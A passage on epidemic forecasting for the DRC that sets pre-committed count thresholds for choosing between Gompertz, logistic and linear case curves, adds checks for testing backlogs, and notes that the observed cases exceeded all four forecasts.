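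The forecaster should then state which counts would separate the curves. If the variance is six times the mean, a count of about 333 cases in one week has a standard deviation of 45. The Gompertz and straight-line forecasts differ by only 82 cases after one week, so one week of data might not be enough to choose between them. After two weeks, the gap is 197 and the standard deviation is about 63, which is usually enough. The forecaster could decide in advance to favour a curve that is levelling off if there are fewer than about 570 new cases in the fortnight, and continued growth if there are more than about 820.

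Testing can still distort case counts, so the forecast should also include a check on them, such as the number of samples waiting to be tested and the share that test positive. If new cases jump while the backlog shrinks, the jump is weak evidence for the exponential curve, because some of those cases may come from older samples.

The table gives no final size, because the July counts were not enough to determine it. It also gives no single best estimate for December. If planners need figures that far ahead, the forecaster can present them as scenarios with stated conditions, as CDC did in June for different levels of isolation.

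The DRC's confirmed cases rose by an average of 89 a day between 14 July and 9 August, or about 1,250 a fortnight, which was above all four forecasts. Under the rule, the forecaster would probably have dropped the logistic and Gompertz curves by the end of July, more than two months before the paper containing them was published.
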